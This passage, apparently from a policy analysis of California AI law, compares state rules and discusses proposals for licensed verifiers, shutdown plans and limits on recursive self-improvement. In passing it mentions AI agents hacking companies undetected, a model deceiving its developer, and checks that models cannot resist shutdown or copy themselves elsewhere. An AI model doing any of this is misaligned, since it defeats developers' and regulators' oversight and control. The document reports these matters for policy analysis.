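| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | Yearly audits from 2030 | None required | Ongoing assessment by licensed verifiers |
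| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Developer must disclose whether it can | No duty | Developer must show it can; the state may order it in an emergency |
| Safety standard | No release at unreasonable risk | The developer's own | The developer's own | Baseline set by the state |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days | 48 hours |

The recommendations go beyond SB 1047 in places. The state could revoke a verifier's licence for lack of independence or skill. According to CalMatters, the recommendations also say officials should consider assigning verifiers to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors, whom the legislature dropped in 2025, and to former employees.

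According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the shutdown plan would have developers work out procedures with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Verifiers would check regularly that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The state would step in only if a company could not or would not act. The agency concedes that a model already running on independent outside servers would be hard to stop, so the plan would do little about stolen weights or models that anyone can download.

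The report also proposes a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The order did not cover this topic. Charlie Bullock of LawAI calls the proposal a ban, while the Governor of California describes it as authority to set a cap. The difference could matter greatly to companies that already use their models for much of their research.

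Early reactions were favourable, though Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) compiled most of them from the governor's own press releases. Governor-elect Becerra said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers rather than wait. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 California Report and now works for Anthropic, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged by progress on issues such as independent evaluation. His comment is some evidence against the fear that companies comfortable with SB 53 would resist further requirements, though it falls short of endorsing a state shutdown power.

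None of this is law yet. Wiener, whose bills started the process, has won a seat in Congress, so someone else will have to get the proposals through the California legislature.

### What the law caused and what the incidents caused

SB 53 influenced other states, since New York and Illinois took most of their wording from it. But New York gave up a stronger bill when it aligned its law with California's, so a modest first law can lead some states to weaken their plans as well as prompt others to legislate.

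The executive order was mostly a response to the incidents. Its preamble cites AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases "undetected for months", and apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons. It mentions no report that a developer filed under SB 53. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) names the Hugging Face attack. Politics may also have contributed, since CalMatters notes that Newsom is widely expected to run for president.

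Some pressure for stronger rules predated both the incidents and SB 53. Legislators introduced SB 813, the bill on independent verifiers, in February 2025, and FastDemocracy records that the Senate passed it 31–7 in January 2026. The Assembly passed it 67–6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, by which time the breach was national news. The incidents may have made that last vote easier, but they did not prompt the bill. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, also reviewed a proposed ballot measure, filed before the summer, that would create a commission to certify frontier AI companies each year and issue emergency orders.

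SB 53 contributed to the order in a more practical way. The order uses the law's term "large frontier developer", raises the question of how to verify documents that the law already requires, and proposes to widen one of the law's definitions. Without SB 53, the agency would have had to start by deciding who should file what, and would probably have needed more than 59 days. Once Cal OES had testified that the breach did not qualify under the law, legislators also had a specific failure to correct. They could see that failure only because the facts about the breach had come out by other means.

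The strategy of collecting evidence first might have worked better under the July 2025 draft. That draft made any theft of weights reportable, along with any loss of control that damaged property or cost someone money, even if nobody was hurt. A model's deception of its developer could be reportable without demonstrating a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Under those definitions, OpenAI would probably have owed the Attorney General a report on the Hugging Face breach by early August, although the company could still have argued that the deception happened during a test designed to provoke it. Because the reports were so short, the wider definitions would have added very little work for companies. The legislature dropped these definitions in the same amendments that removed the audits, which would not have begun until 2030 anyway.
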